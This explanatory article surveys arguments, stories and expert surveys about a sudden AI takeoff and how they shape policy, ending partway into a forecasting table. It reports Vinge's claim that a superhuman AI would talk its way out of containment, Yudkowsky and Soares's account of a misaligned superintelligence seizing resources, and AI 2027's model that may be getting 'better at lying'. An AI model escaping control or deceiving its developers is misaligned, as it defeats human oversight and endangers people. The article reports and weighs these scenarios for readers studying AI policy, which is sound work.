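# Hopes and Fears of a Sudden AI Takeoff, and How They Shape Policy

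## What is an AI singularity, and when are expectations about it polarised?

An AI singularity is a hypothetical point after which artificial intelligence (AI) improves so fast that people can no longer predict or steer what follows. Most writers who expect one think it will come from an intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating rate. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A sudden takeoff would take days to months, and a gradual one would take years to decades. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

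People have felt both hope and dread about the idea of a singularity since the 1950s, and they often argue about different parts of it. The parts are easiest to see in the order three writers added them.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, gave the argument its standard form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly like this:

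1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993) quotes this condition in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

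The step from "better than people" to "better than itself" is sounder than it looks, because people designed the first machine, and a machine that designs better than they do ought to be able to improve on their work. The claim that this step keeps repeating is weaker. Each new machine faces a harder design problem than the last, and nothing in the definitions guarantees that its extra skill will outweigh the extra difficulty. The premises also don't specify how long each generation takes. Ten years fits them as well as a week, so anyone who concludes from Good's argument that takeoff would be sudden is relying on a separate assumption about speed.

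Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society in "an unimaginable way", but nobody had built one by the century's end.

### What Vinge and Kurzweil added

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the AI singularity its name and most of its drama. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but he seems to have meant accelerating technology in general. Vinge tied the word to minds greater than human ones, and called the singularity a point "where our models must be discarded". He reported that writers of technically careful science fiction already felt an opaque wall across the future, because their most diligent extrapolations led to things they could not describe.

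He also argued that the change might come almost instantly. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would, he thought, be as far beyond us as we are beyond animals. He doubted that anyone could contain them. A machine that thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually talk its way out, and rules strict enough to make it safe would make it less able than unrestricted rivals. He thought a ban would only ensure that somebody else built such machines first.

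Most of this is reasoning by analogy, as Vinge admitted when discussing what would happen a month or a day after the event. But he did give dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended. He also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design, and the world would have very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up".

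Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a mass readership and made it sound much more welcome. The first chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* describes the Singularity as a period rather than a point, during which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Much as in Good's account, machine intelligence gains access to its own design and improves itself in ever faster cycles until, as Kurzweil puts it in answers to readers, "unenhanced" human intelligence cannot follow. He specifies "unenhanced" because he expects people to keep up by merging with their machines.

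Kurzweil set the date of the Singularity at 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation, starting from his estimate that a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. It finds that the date rests largely on extrapolated hardware trends, plus a guess about how much machine computation would disrupt society on a large scale. The date is therefore little evidence of whether a self-improving loop will start. The publisher's description of Kurzweil's later book keeps 2045, but puts superintelligent AI in the 2030s and uses "Singularity" only for the moment when people connect their brains to it.

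Amnon Eden, who ran a London think tank on the subject, thought this double meaning had done damage. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) observes that accounts of a machine singularity are often dystopian, while accounts of human enhancement are usually utopian, and that the press confuses the two. Some of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists therefore arises because they are describing different events.

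### Four claims under one name

Even when applied only to machines, "singularity" can stand for four separate claims: that progress will be sudden, that it will be unpredictable, that it will escape human control, and that it will turn out well or badly. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Vinge held the first three and leaned towards "pretty bad" on the fourth.

An engineer might expect a singularity only in the sense of a sudden advance. She might expect AI to go from human level to far beyond it in six months, but still to follow instructions and to have effects that economists can sketch in advance. She may leave open whether those effects are welcome. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already expected the "explosion" without knowing whether it would lead to a utopia or to extermination. The Singularity Institute, a research group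 that worked on the risks of an intelligence explosion, also declined to predict the outcome, arguing that trying to influence it would be pointless if it were already settled.

Gradual change can still have unpredictable results. Someone in 1450 could have watched the printing press spread over decades, with rulers and guilds regulating it at every step, and still had no idea what Europe would look like in 1650. Great intelligence also doesn't necessarily make a mind unpredictable. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor points out that creatures which live at our expense survive by anticipating the few human habits that matter to them, and suggests that people might anticipate far superior minds in the same limited way.

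People can also lose control slowly and in plain view. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, discusses scenarios in which AI takes over work, culture and administration piece by piece, and institutions gradually stop serving human interests. The scholars who wrote those scenarios regard them as catastrophes, though a reader could accept the forecast and be glad to hand over the work. Whether people judge an outcome good or bad is also separate from how fast, foreseeable or controllable they expect AI to be. A trade unionist may expect slow, foreseeable AI that stays firmly under its owners' control, and consider that the worst possible outcome.

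The four claims do support one another as evidence. A takeoff of weeks leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes than one of decades, so someone who comes to expect a sudden takeoff has some reason to worry more about control. But that reason is not conclusive, and if a survey question mentions only "the singularity", researchers cannot tell which of the four claims respondents have in mind.

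### The main objections, and the replies

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016), an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but argued that a runaway singularity was improbable.

Walsh's best-known argument concerns diminishing returns. AI projects, he observed, tend to make easy gains early and then struggle. Suppose a system starts at 1 and gains a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, with each gain half the size of the one before. It keeps improving but never reaches 2. The limit, however, depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain is nine tenths of the one before, the same system climbs towards 6, and if the gains are constant, it has no ceiling. A ceiling is also reassuring only if it is near human level. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012), an AI theorist at the Australian National University,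 noted that humans are more intelligent than dogs and dogs than worms, and saw no good argument that the series stops with us. Walsh answers that there is equally little reason to place the limit far above us. Since neither can say where the limit lies, Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow was too strong.

A different worry is about measurement. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so whether intelligence "explodes" depends partly on the ruler. Hutter gives a neat case. Let a chess program's strength *I* rise steadily from 0 towards perfect play at 1, which is hardly an explosion. Score the same program as 1/(1 − *I*) and its strength goes to infinity. Walsh adds that many proponents claim only exponential growth, which stays finite at every date, whereas a singularity in the mathematician's sense needs a curve like 1/(1 − *t*), which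 has no finite value at *t* = 1. (The first curve arises when the rate of improvement is proportional to the current level, the second when it is proportional to the level squared.)

All this counts against loose talk of infinite intelligence. It does less to weaken the practical worry about a sudden takeoff, because changing how we measure intelligence does not change how quickly events happen. If the first AI whose work no research team can follow arrives three months after the first that matches a good team, the gap is three months on any scale of intelligence. Small differences on a bounded scale may also matter a great deal. Hutter compares them to the split seconds that decide a race. Forecasts about specific tasks and dates avoid most of the difficulty of measuring intelligence.

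People also confuse speed with intelligence. Hutter cites an argument by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which supposes that computing speed doubles after every two years of research work and that AI systems do the research. Because each doubling also makes the AI researchers faster, the first takes two years, the next one year, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hutter replied that this is an explosion of speed. If minds and their surroundings accelerate together, the minds notice nothing, and an outside observer may see only noise. Vinge had made a similar point that even a thousand years of dog life, lived by a dog's mind running at very high speed, may not add up to any human insight.

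But Hutter also argued that if a thinker speeds up while the world around it does not, it has more time to reflect on each observation and should make better decisions, until it runs short of information. Faster machines would then gain most in work limited by the speed of thought, such as mathematics, and less in work that must wait for a chemical reaction or a chip factory. A sudden takeoff is therefore more plausible in some kinds of work than in others.

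### Stories and forecasts that act on the world

These arguments reach the public as narratives, stories that link a cause, an expected future and a recommended response. In Good's version, machines will design machines and human intelligence will fall behind, so people should build the first one soon and keep it docile. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." When Walsh quotes the paper's famous passage half a century later, he stops just before the condition about docility, so a reader who sees only his shortened version gets the prediction without the advice.

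Framing is presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out and others recede. For example, two articles can carry the same forecast of superhuman AI by 2035, one next to a paragraph on new medicines and the other next to a paragraph on layoffs. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, whichever side they take. AI has low salience for a voter who tells a pollster that it frightens her but chooses a candidate based on the price of rent.

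Stories about the future can also alter what they describe, which stories about the past mostly cannot. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic illustration in 1948, which Jedlička applies to AI. Depositors believe a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, by which he meant a belief that starts out false. The term "performative expectation" is broader. It covers any forecast that changes behaviour and so helps to bring about or prevent what it forecasts, whether or not it was reasonable from the start.

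Sociologists of technology have studied how expectations take effect in laboratories and ministries. Harro van Lente described how a promise about a technology becomes a requirement once enough people accept it, so that researchers must deliver what was promised and funders ask why they have not. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup et al., 2006) argues that expectations guide research, lend it legitimacy and attract investment. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, believes that this is now happening with superintelligence. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he writes that investors pay because AGI seems near, and that researchers follow the money while other approaches to AI are left short of funding. His claim is hard to test, because it depends on what investors would have done without that expectation.

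Jedlička argues that belief in an approaching singularity may instead rouse enough opposition to stop it. He uses the term "social singularity" for a social rupture caused by anticipation of the singularity. This makes forecasts harder to score, since a predicted disaster may fail to happen because the forecaster was wrong or because people acted on the warning.

### Three senses of polarisation

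When commentators call opinion on AI polarised, they mean that opinions lie far apart, that opinions line up with party or group, or that the groups dislike each other. An invented poll shows the difference. Eight people, four from each of two parties, rate how likely a sudden takeoff is within ten years, from 0 (impossible) to 10 (certain), and how warmly they feel towards the other party's supporters, from 0 to 100.

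| | Answers on a sudden takeoff | Average | Average warmth towards the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 0, 1, 9, 10 | 5 | 70 |
| Party B | 0, 1, 9, 10 | 5 | 70 |

Opinions in this example could hardly be further apart, since nobody gives an answer between 1 and 9. But we can't predict a person's answer from their party, and the parties get along. If the four low answers all came from Party A and the four high ones from Party B, the answers would be just as spread out but perfectly sorted by party. Hostility is separate from both spread and sorting, because the warmth scores could drop to 10 even if all eight people answered 5.

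A wide spread of forecasts among experts is evidence of polarisation in the first sense only. Pollsters must break answers down by party or group to detect sorting, and ask how people feel about one another to detect hostility. People who disagree about what will happen may also still agree about what to do. Someone who puts the chance of a sudden takeoff at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 60 per cent may both want the same safety test, if the first thinks 5 per cent is already too high.

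In 2016 Walsh wrote that deep learning algorithms had not improved themselves and that every advance in their design had come from human effort. By 2026 frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, reported that AI was doing a growing share of AI research. People disagree about whether this is Good's loop, sustaining itself and accelerating, or a powerful tool used by researchers who still choose the problems and check the results.

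## Which stories about sudden AI progress compete, and who tells them?

People have to decide whether to expect a leap in AI before they can argue about whether it would be good or bad. Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that public debate routinely skips this step because arguing about good and bad grabs more attention. They call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics".

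Geoffrey Hinton and Marc Andreessen are both transformationalists, though they disagree about whether to fear AI. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 over his fears about it, while Andreessen, a venture capitalist, calls people with such fears naive or self-interested. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said that he is "mildly depressed". Sceptics disagree with both men because they don't expect AGI to arrive, so they expect it neither to cure cancer nor to kill people.

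Fisher and Severini trace the split to assumptions about whether machines can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether new ideas arrive faster than new obstacles. The last of these matters most for a sudden takeoff, and it also lay behind Walsh's argument about diminishing returns. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so society must double its research effort in that time to keep progress steady. Transformationalists reply that AI could supply the effort. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, forecast that each leading lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI took over research and engineering.

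Fisher and Severini conclude that science cannot prove any answer to these questions. That seems right for the distant future but too strong for the next few years, because researchers can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research.

### Five stories on one map

People who publicly defend a position on AI takeoff fall roughly into five groups. The first three expect AI to remake the world within years of matching human ability, though not always within the days or months that would count as a sudden takeoff.

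| Story | How fast and how large? | Good or bad? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Fast and enormous | Good | Build quickly and spread access |
| Extinction | Fast and enormous | Catastrophic | Halt by international agreement |
| National race | Fast and enormous | Good if the right country wins | Get there first and guard the models |
| Normal technology | Large, but over decades | Depends on how institutions adapt | Steer deployment and build resilience |
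| Present harms | No superintelligence in sight | Bad already | Curb the companies and today's systems |

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, tells the best-known story of abundance. In "The Gentle Singularity", an essay of June 2025, he wrote that takeoff had begun and that OpenAI had "recently built systems that are smarter than people in many ways". Jackson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’*, reports that Altman expected robots to eventually build the infrastructure that AI runs on, making further progress cheaper. Altman accepted that people would lose jobs. He called the singularity "gentle" because he expected people to get used to each step before the next one came. He advised making AI systems safe first, then making them cheap and widely available.

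Andreessen is a less patient techno-optimist who wants developers to be free to build as fast as they can. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) quote him calling AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", and complain that writers like him expect it to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. The weak point in this view is its assumption that progress is limited mainly by a lack of intelligence. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer Yascha Mounk recalls someone from Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and promising that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. Nine years later, he says, California's housing crisis was as bad as ever.

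Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, tell the starkest fearful story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train a huge network until it behaves well instead of writing its goals themselves, so they can't be sure what those goals are. In their view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reasons to take the energy and materials people need to live, and people would have no chance to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt work toward superintelligence worldwide and monitor the chips it requires.

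A slow takeoff would give developers time to learn from the failures of weaker systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that lessons from an AI too weak to escape may not apply to one that can escape.

A third group thinks one nation can win the race to superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that it should be the United States. If automated research made the leading country's progress ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, so even a small lead could settle who dominates. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to protect the labs' secrets and make sure America reached superintelligence first.

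But winning is worth something only if the winner can control what it has built. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) describes a race in which China steals an American model, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and the leading company presses on although its safety team cannot tell whether its newest model has become more honest or just better at lying. The paper presents this scenario as a forecast, not as advice. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, also disputes the premise that China will race whatever others do. "China is also concerned about this," he told Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

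Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote the main account of gradual AI progress, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They advise governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the capacity to cope with unforeseen harms. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, takes them to imply that new laws against AGI catastrophes would be premature and misdirected. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but people may believe promises of abundance for the same reason, and their motives don't show which account is right.

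Critics who focus on present harms think talk of superintelligence distracts from the people who own the machines. "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists," the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in November 2026, adding that no superintelligence was coming. O'Sullivan describes tech "prophets" who claim that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further and connect techno-optimism to authoritarian politics and eugenics. The education writer Audrey Watters also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's calmer label for AI in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk she gave to a university audience.

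These critics generally want limits on surveillance, automated warfare, workplace monitoring and the power of AI companies. Their argument that talk of future dangers distracts from these problems is strongest where attention and legislative time are scarce. It is weaker as a reason to ignore future dangers, since a rule requiring AI companies to allow outside inspection could help with both.

### Why *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" reach different forecasts

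The two texts appeared two weeks apart in April 2025, by coincidence, and readers have since treated them as opposite ends of the debate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the *AI 2027* team, which also included the forecaster Eli Lifland, the safety researcher Thomas Larsen and the blogger Scott Alexander.

Their scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that trains AI to do AI research. They measure the effect with a multiplier, where 1.5 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and about 3 in January 2027. By March the company is running 200,000 copies of a model that codes better than any person, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. Even then, its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because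 experiments take time and extra coding brings diminishing returns. OpenBrain then uses its AI coders to train AI in the skills it still lacks, such as choosing which experiments to run, and by the end of 2027 AI outdoes people at every task.

The authors don't think this can go on forever. If the cost of training a given model halves every year and the multiplier jumps to 100, the cost would then halve every 3.65 days. But if ordinary research would have reached its limits after five to ten more halvings, the faster research would reach them within 18 to 37 days. Such a short burst could still be momentous, because it would fit up to a decade of progress into a few weeks.

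In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander describes two bleak outcomes. A misaligned AI, whose aims differ from what its makers intended, could turn on people as early as 2030. If developers do align it, power passes by default to a few dozen tech oligarchs and US officials, which he calls "technofeudalism".

Narayanan and Kapoor instead describe a long series of steps between a better model and a changed society, in a follow-up essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Companies have to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adjust. Each step can only go so fast. Suppose a medicine takes ten years to reach patients, two in the laboratory and eight in trials and approval. If AI makes the laboratory work a hundred times faster, patients still wait about eight years. Improving the AI's own design won't shorten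 the trials, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor gave self-improvement so little space in their original essay.

The AI 2027 team replies that an AI able to do whatever top experts can do would also work on the slow steps. In its scenario, rivalry between China and the United States pushes governments to remove obstacles, for example by creating special economic zones. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. More intelligence would help little there, because the obstacle is a lack of agreement. War or the fear of it has sometimes produced such agreement quickly, so this part of the dispute is as much about politics as about computing.

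The teams also trust different evidence. *AI 2027* relies heavily on a trend reported by METR, a group that tests AI models. The length of coding task that AI could handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend keeps speeding up, by March 2027 AI could manage, with 80 per cent reliability, tasks that take a skilled person years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a high score on such tests shows that AI can do the job, and look instead at how much people use AI. They noted in September 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users turned to one of OpenAI's "thinking" models on any given day, nearly a year after the company released them. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. These numbers are evidence against instant adoption, but they are early and come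 from the use of tools much weaker than the ones imagined in *AI 2027*.

The stories also differ on whether greater capability makes an AI more powerful. The commentator dkalish, summarising a May 2025 debate between Lifland and Kapoor in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, considers this the central disagreement. The superintelligence view assumes that a more capable model will also be more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor say power depends on what people and institutions let a system do, so society can keep a very capable AI in check. They think controlling AI without first aligning it isn't especially hard. Lifland expects human monitors to be useful only briefly, until AI does the monitoring better.

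Some of the quarrel came from a misreading of the title. *AI 2027* has superhuman AI arriving in 2027 because the team thought that was the most likely single year, not because they thought it would probably arrive by then. Suppose a forecaster puts a 20 per cent chance on 2027 and 10 per cent on each of the next eight years. Her most likely year is 2027, but the chances add up to 50 per cent only at the end of 2030. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began to write. That median had moved to 2028 by publication, and Alexander admitted that they kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

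### What the two teams agree on

In July 2025, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini and members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near term. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

The essay's central term is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top people in virtually everything. Both teams accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether it will arrive that soon. At the time, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than their April estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody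 will build strong AGI in a laboratory, because the system would have to learn from long experience of the outside world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

The forecasts were surprisingly alike for the years before 2029. Both teams thought AI might beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but might still botch a request at the end of 2029 to book a flight to Paris. They thought the world would probably look much the same in early 2029 as it did in 2025, and that AI would not yet discover new science independently.

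They also agreed on many policies. Both said developers should have to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, governments should hire people who understand the technology, and nobody should let current AI run critical systems on its own. Both also said that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Someone who thinks an explosion is unlikely can still want to know if one has started, and transparency does little harm if none happens.

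Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a "middle ground" between the two accounts risks being an inconsistent mixture. But it looks coherent to say that software and mathematics could leap ahead in months while hospitals, courts and building sites lag by decades. Narayanan partly allows for this. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine learning researchers, he said AI was advancing very rapidly in their field, and that his framework would hold unless something like self-improvement broke the continuity. He still denied that any lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

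The AI 2027 team's review of its own predictions is also mixed. According to the blog Second Thoughts, the team reported that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, but that AI had accelerated AI research by only 17 per cent of the amount forecast for that point. The second shortfall is more serious because the rest of the scenario depends on AI speeding up research.

### Hope and fear from the same speaker

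Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has told both stories at length. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) imagined AI compressing 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026) described what the same AI might do if people misused it or lost control of it, and by September 2026 he was calling for the industry to pace itself. In *AI #154*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, was disappointed by the second essay's treatment of extinction and of people who worry about extinction more than Amodei does.

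Amodei's two essays are consistent. In both, he assumes that very capable AI is coming soon and that whether it turns out well or badly depends on what people do.

Meta changed its emphasis more abruptly. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs, put Alexandr Wang in charge, and told staff that superintelligence would be "the beginning of a new era for humanity", according to Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity*. A month later he promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them reach their goals. On 22 November 2026 Wang wrote on X that superintelligence was "arriving" and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences.

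Wang was responding to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at rival company Anthropic, that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Raj (2026) noted in *Superintelligence is arriving* that mathematicians were still checking the proof. Wang reasoned that AI research is much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so AI will soon be able to automate it and improve itself. He thought biology, weapons and the economy might then advance faster than anyone could understand or monitor. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of something "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

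If the proof holds, it will be a remarkable achievement and will cast doubt on the two teams' shared forecast that AI would not discover new science independently before 2029, although Alpöge worked alongside Claude. Wang's next claim is less certain. He wrote that AI now needs "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", rather than more intelligence, to surpass people everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those same things to take decades. Wang and the gradualists seem to agree about what remains to be done but disagree about how long it will take.

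His post also contained the hopeful story. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI, called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable, and said the industry could still build a technology that gives everyone more control over their lives if it left its "default path". The next day he wrote that "this path is not inevitable". ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces text in which he also praised Meta for delaying a model and putting more money into safety. Such warnings can also make the company that issues them look good. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the post's main point but noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should step in.

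Others took the same news as proof of what they already believed. Elon Musk wrote "Welcome to the Singularity", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

### Whose voices carry furthest

Wang's post got a response from Congress within hours, and studies of public debate suggest that the industry was already prominent. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). Nearly 60 per cent of the articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study covers one country, predates ChatGPT and concerns AI in general, so it doesn't show who leads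 the argument about superintelligence today.

Fisher and Severini describe a similar pattern in policymaking, though they didn't count voices. Political leaders have often deferred to a loose community of computer scientists, tech executives and think-tank researchers. When the Center for AI Safety published its warning about extinction in 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited it within two weeks as the view of "scientists and experts", without mentioning the many who disagreed. Fisher and Severini want historians, philosophers and political theorists to have more say, but they partly blame universities, where scholars have tended to dismiss questions about the long-run future of technology.

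Politics sorts people differently again. Kate Gage, executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, drew up a classification of six factions in US AI politics according to their beliefs, funders and policy positions. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, lists them as follows:

- The Tech Right expects abundance, thinks regulation protects established firms and helps China, and wants one federal law to override the states.
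- AI Safety thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for frontier developers now.
- AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI and not the technology, and want to make the industry's money toxic in politics.
- MAGA Populists distrust Big Tech from the right and have turned against data centres.
- AI Ethics has influence but spends nothing on elections.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills.

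These are one analyst's categories, and they fit a country with two parties and expensive campaigns better than they would fit most others. They also don't match the five stories. OpenAI's president helps fund the Tech Right's election network and Anthropic gives to the safety side's, although the leaders of both companies expect AI to transform the world. AI Populists and MAGA Populists both oppose new data centres, and a voter can join them in that without having an opinion about takeoff.

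## How far do experts disagree about a sudden leap?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, first asked AI researchers about the intelligence explosion in 2016. Respondents rated how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: once AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technology, including AI itself, and in less than five years this loop could make progress more than ten times faster. Twelve per cent called it quite likely, 17 per cent likely, 21 per cent about even, 24 per cent unlikely and 26 per cent quite unlikely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. About half of those who answered the question gave the argument at least an even chance, as in 2016.

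Opinions in 2016 were widely spread rather than split into two camps. Each of the five answers drew between an eighth and a quarter of respondents. Respondents could also accept the argument without expecting an acceleration soon, because it only covers what happens once AI does nearly all the research. The argument is also only about speed, so a researcher who expects a tenfold acceleration may still think that people will stay in charge.

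AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

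But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the even-odds year was 2098, which is 56 years after the 2042 date for every task. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close, and the survey team could not fully explain the gap. The difference in wording moved the date more than ten times as far as the five-year shift between the last two surveys. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the date AI researchers expect should also quote 2098.

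On average, the same researchers put the chance that AI will lead to human extinction, or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 18 per cent. The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The average is higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. About a quarter put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

### Who answers these surveys

AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The 90 per cent who did not answer may think differently from those who did. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 researchers worry about AI risk, and that 20 per cent of the worried ones reply but only 10 per cent of the rest do. There would be 40 replies from worried researchers and 80 from others, so a third of the respondents would be worried, compared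 with a fifth of all the researchers. Sending ten times as many invitations would not change that proportion if the reply rates stayed the same.

Grace and colleagues checked in 2023 whether some groups were more likely to reply to their survey than others. Such checks help with traits that a survey team can look up for everyone it invited, but not with opinions, which the team can't look up for people who didn't reply.

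AI Impacts' invitation list also probably under-represents staff at frontier developers, because these companies have published less and less at the venues it draws on, as Portfolio reports. They see unreleased models first and have the most money at stake in them. Including more of these staff would probably make the forecasts earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

Any bias in the AI Impacts surveys may have changed over time, which could distort the trend, because the first sample came from two conferences and the latest from six venues. The newest answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. A smaller poll from October 2026 gives some idea of more recent opinion. The publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about recursive self-improvement, which it defined as an AI helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human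 involvement. They disagreed about whether this already exists as well as when it might arrive. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26 per cent thought it already existed, 21 per cent expected it within two years, 35 per cent expected it to take between three and 25 years, and 3 per cent said it would never happen.

### Economists, forecasters and AI company staff

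The most detailed comparison between kinds of expert is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. It surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers at US think tanks and institutes, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with a verified record of unusually accurate predictions. Each respondent estimated how likely three scenarios were for 2030.

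| Scenario | Research | Software | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | AI handles half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes |
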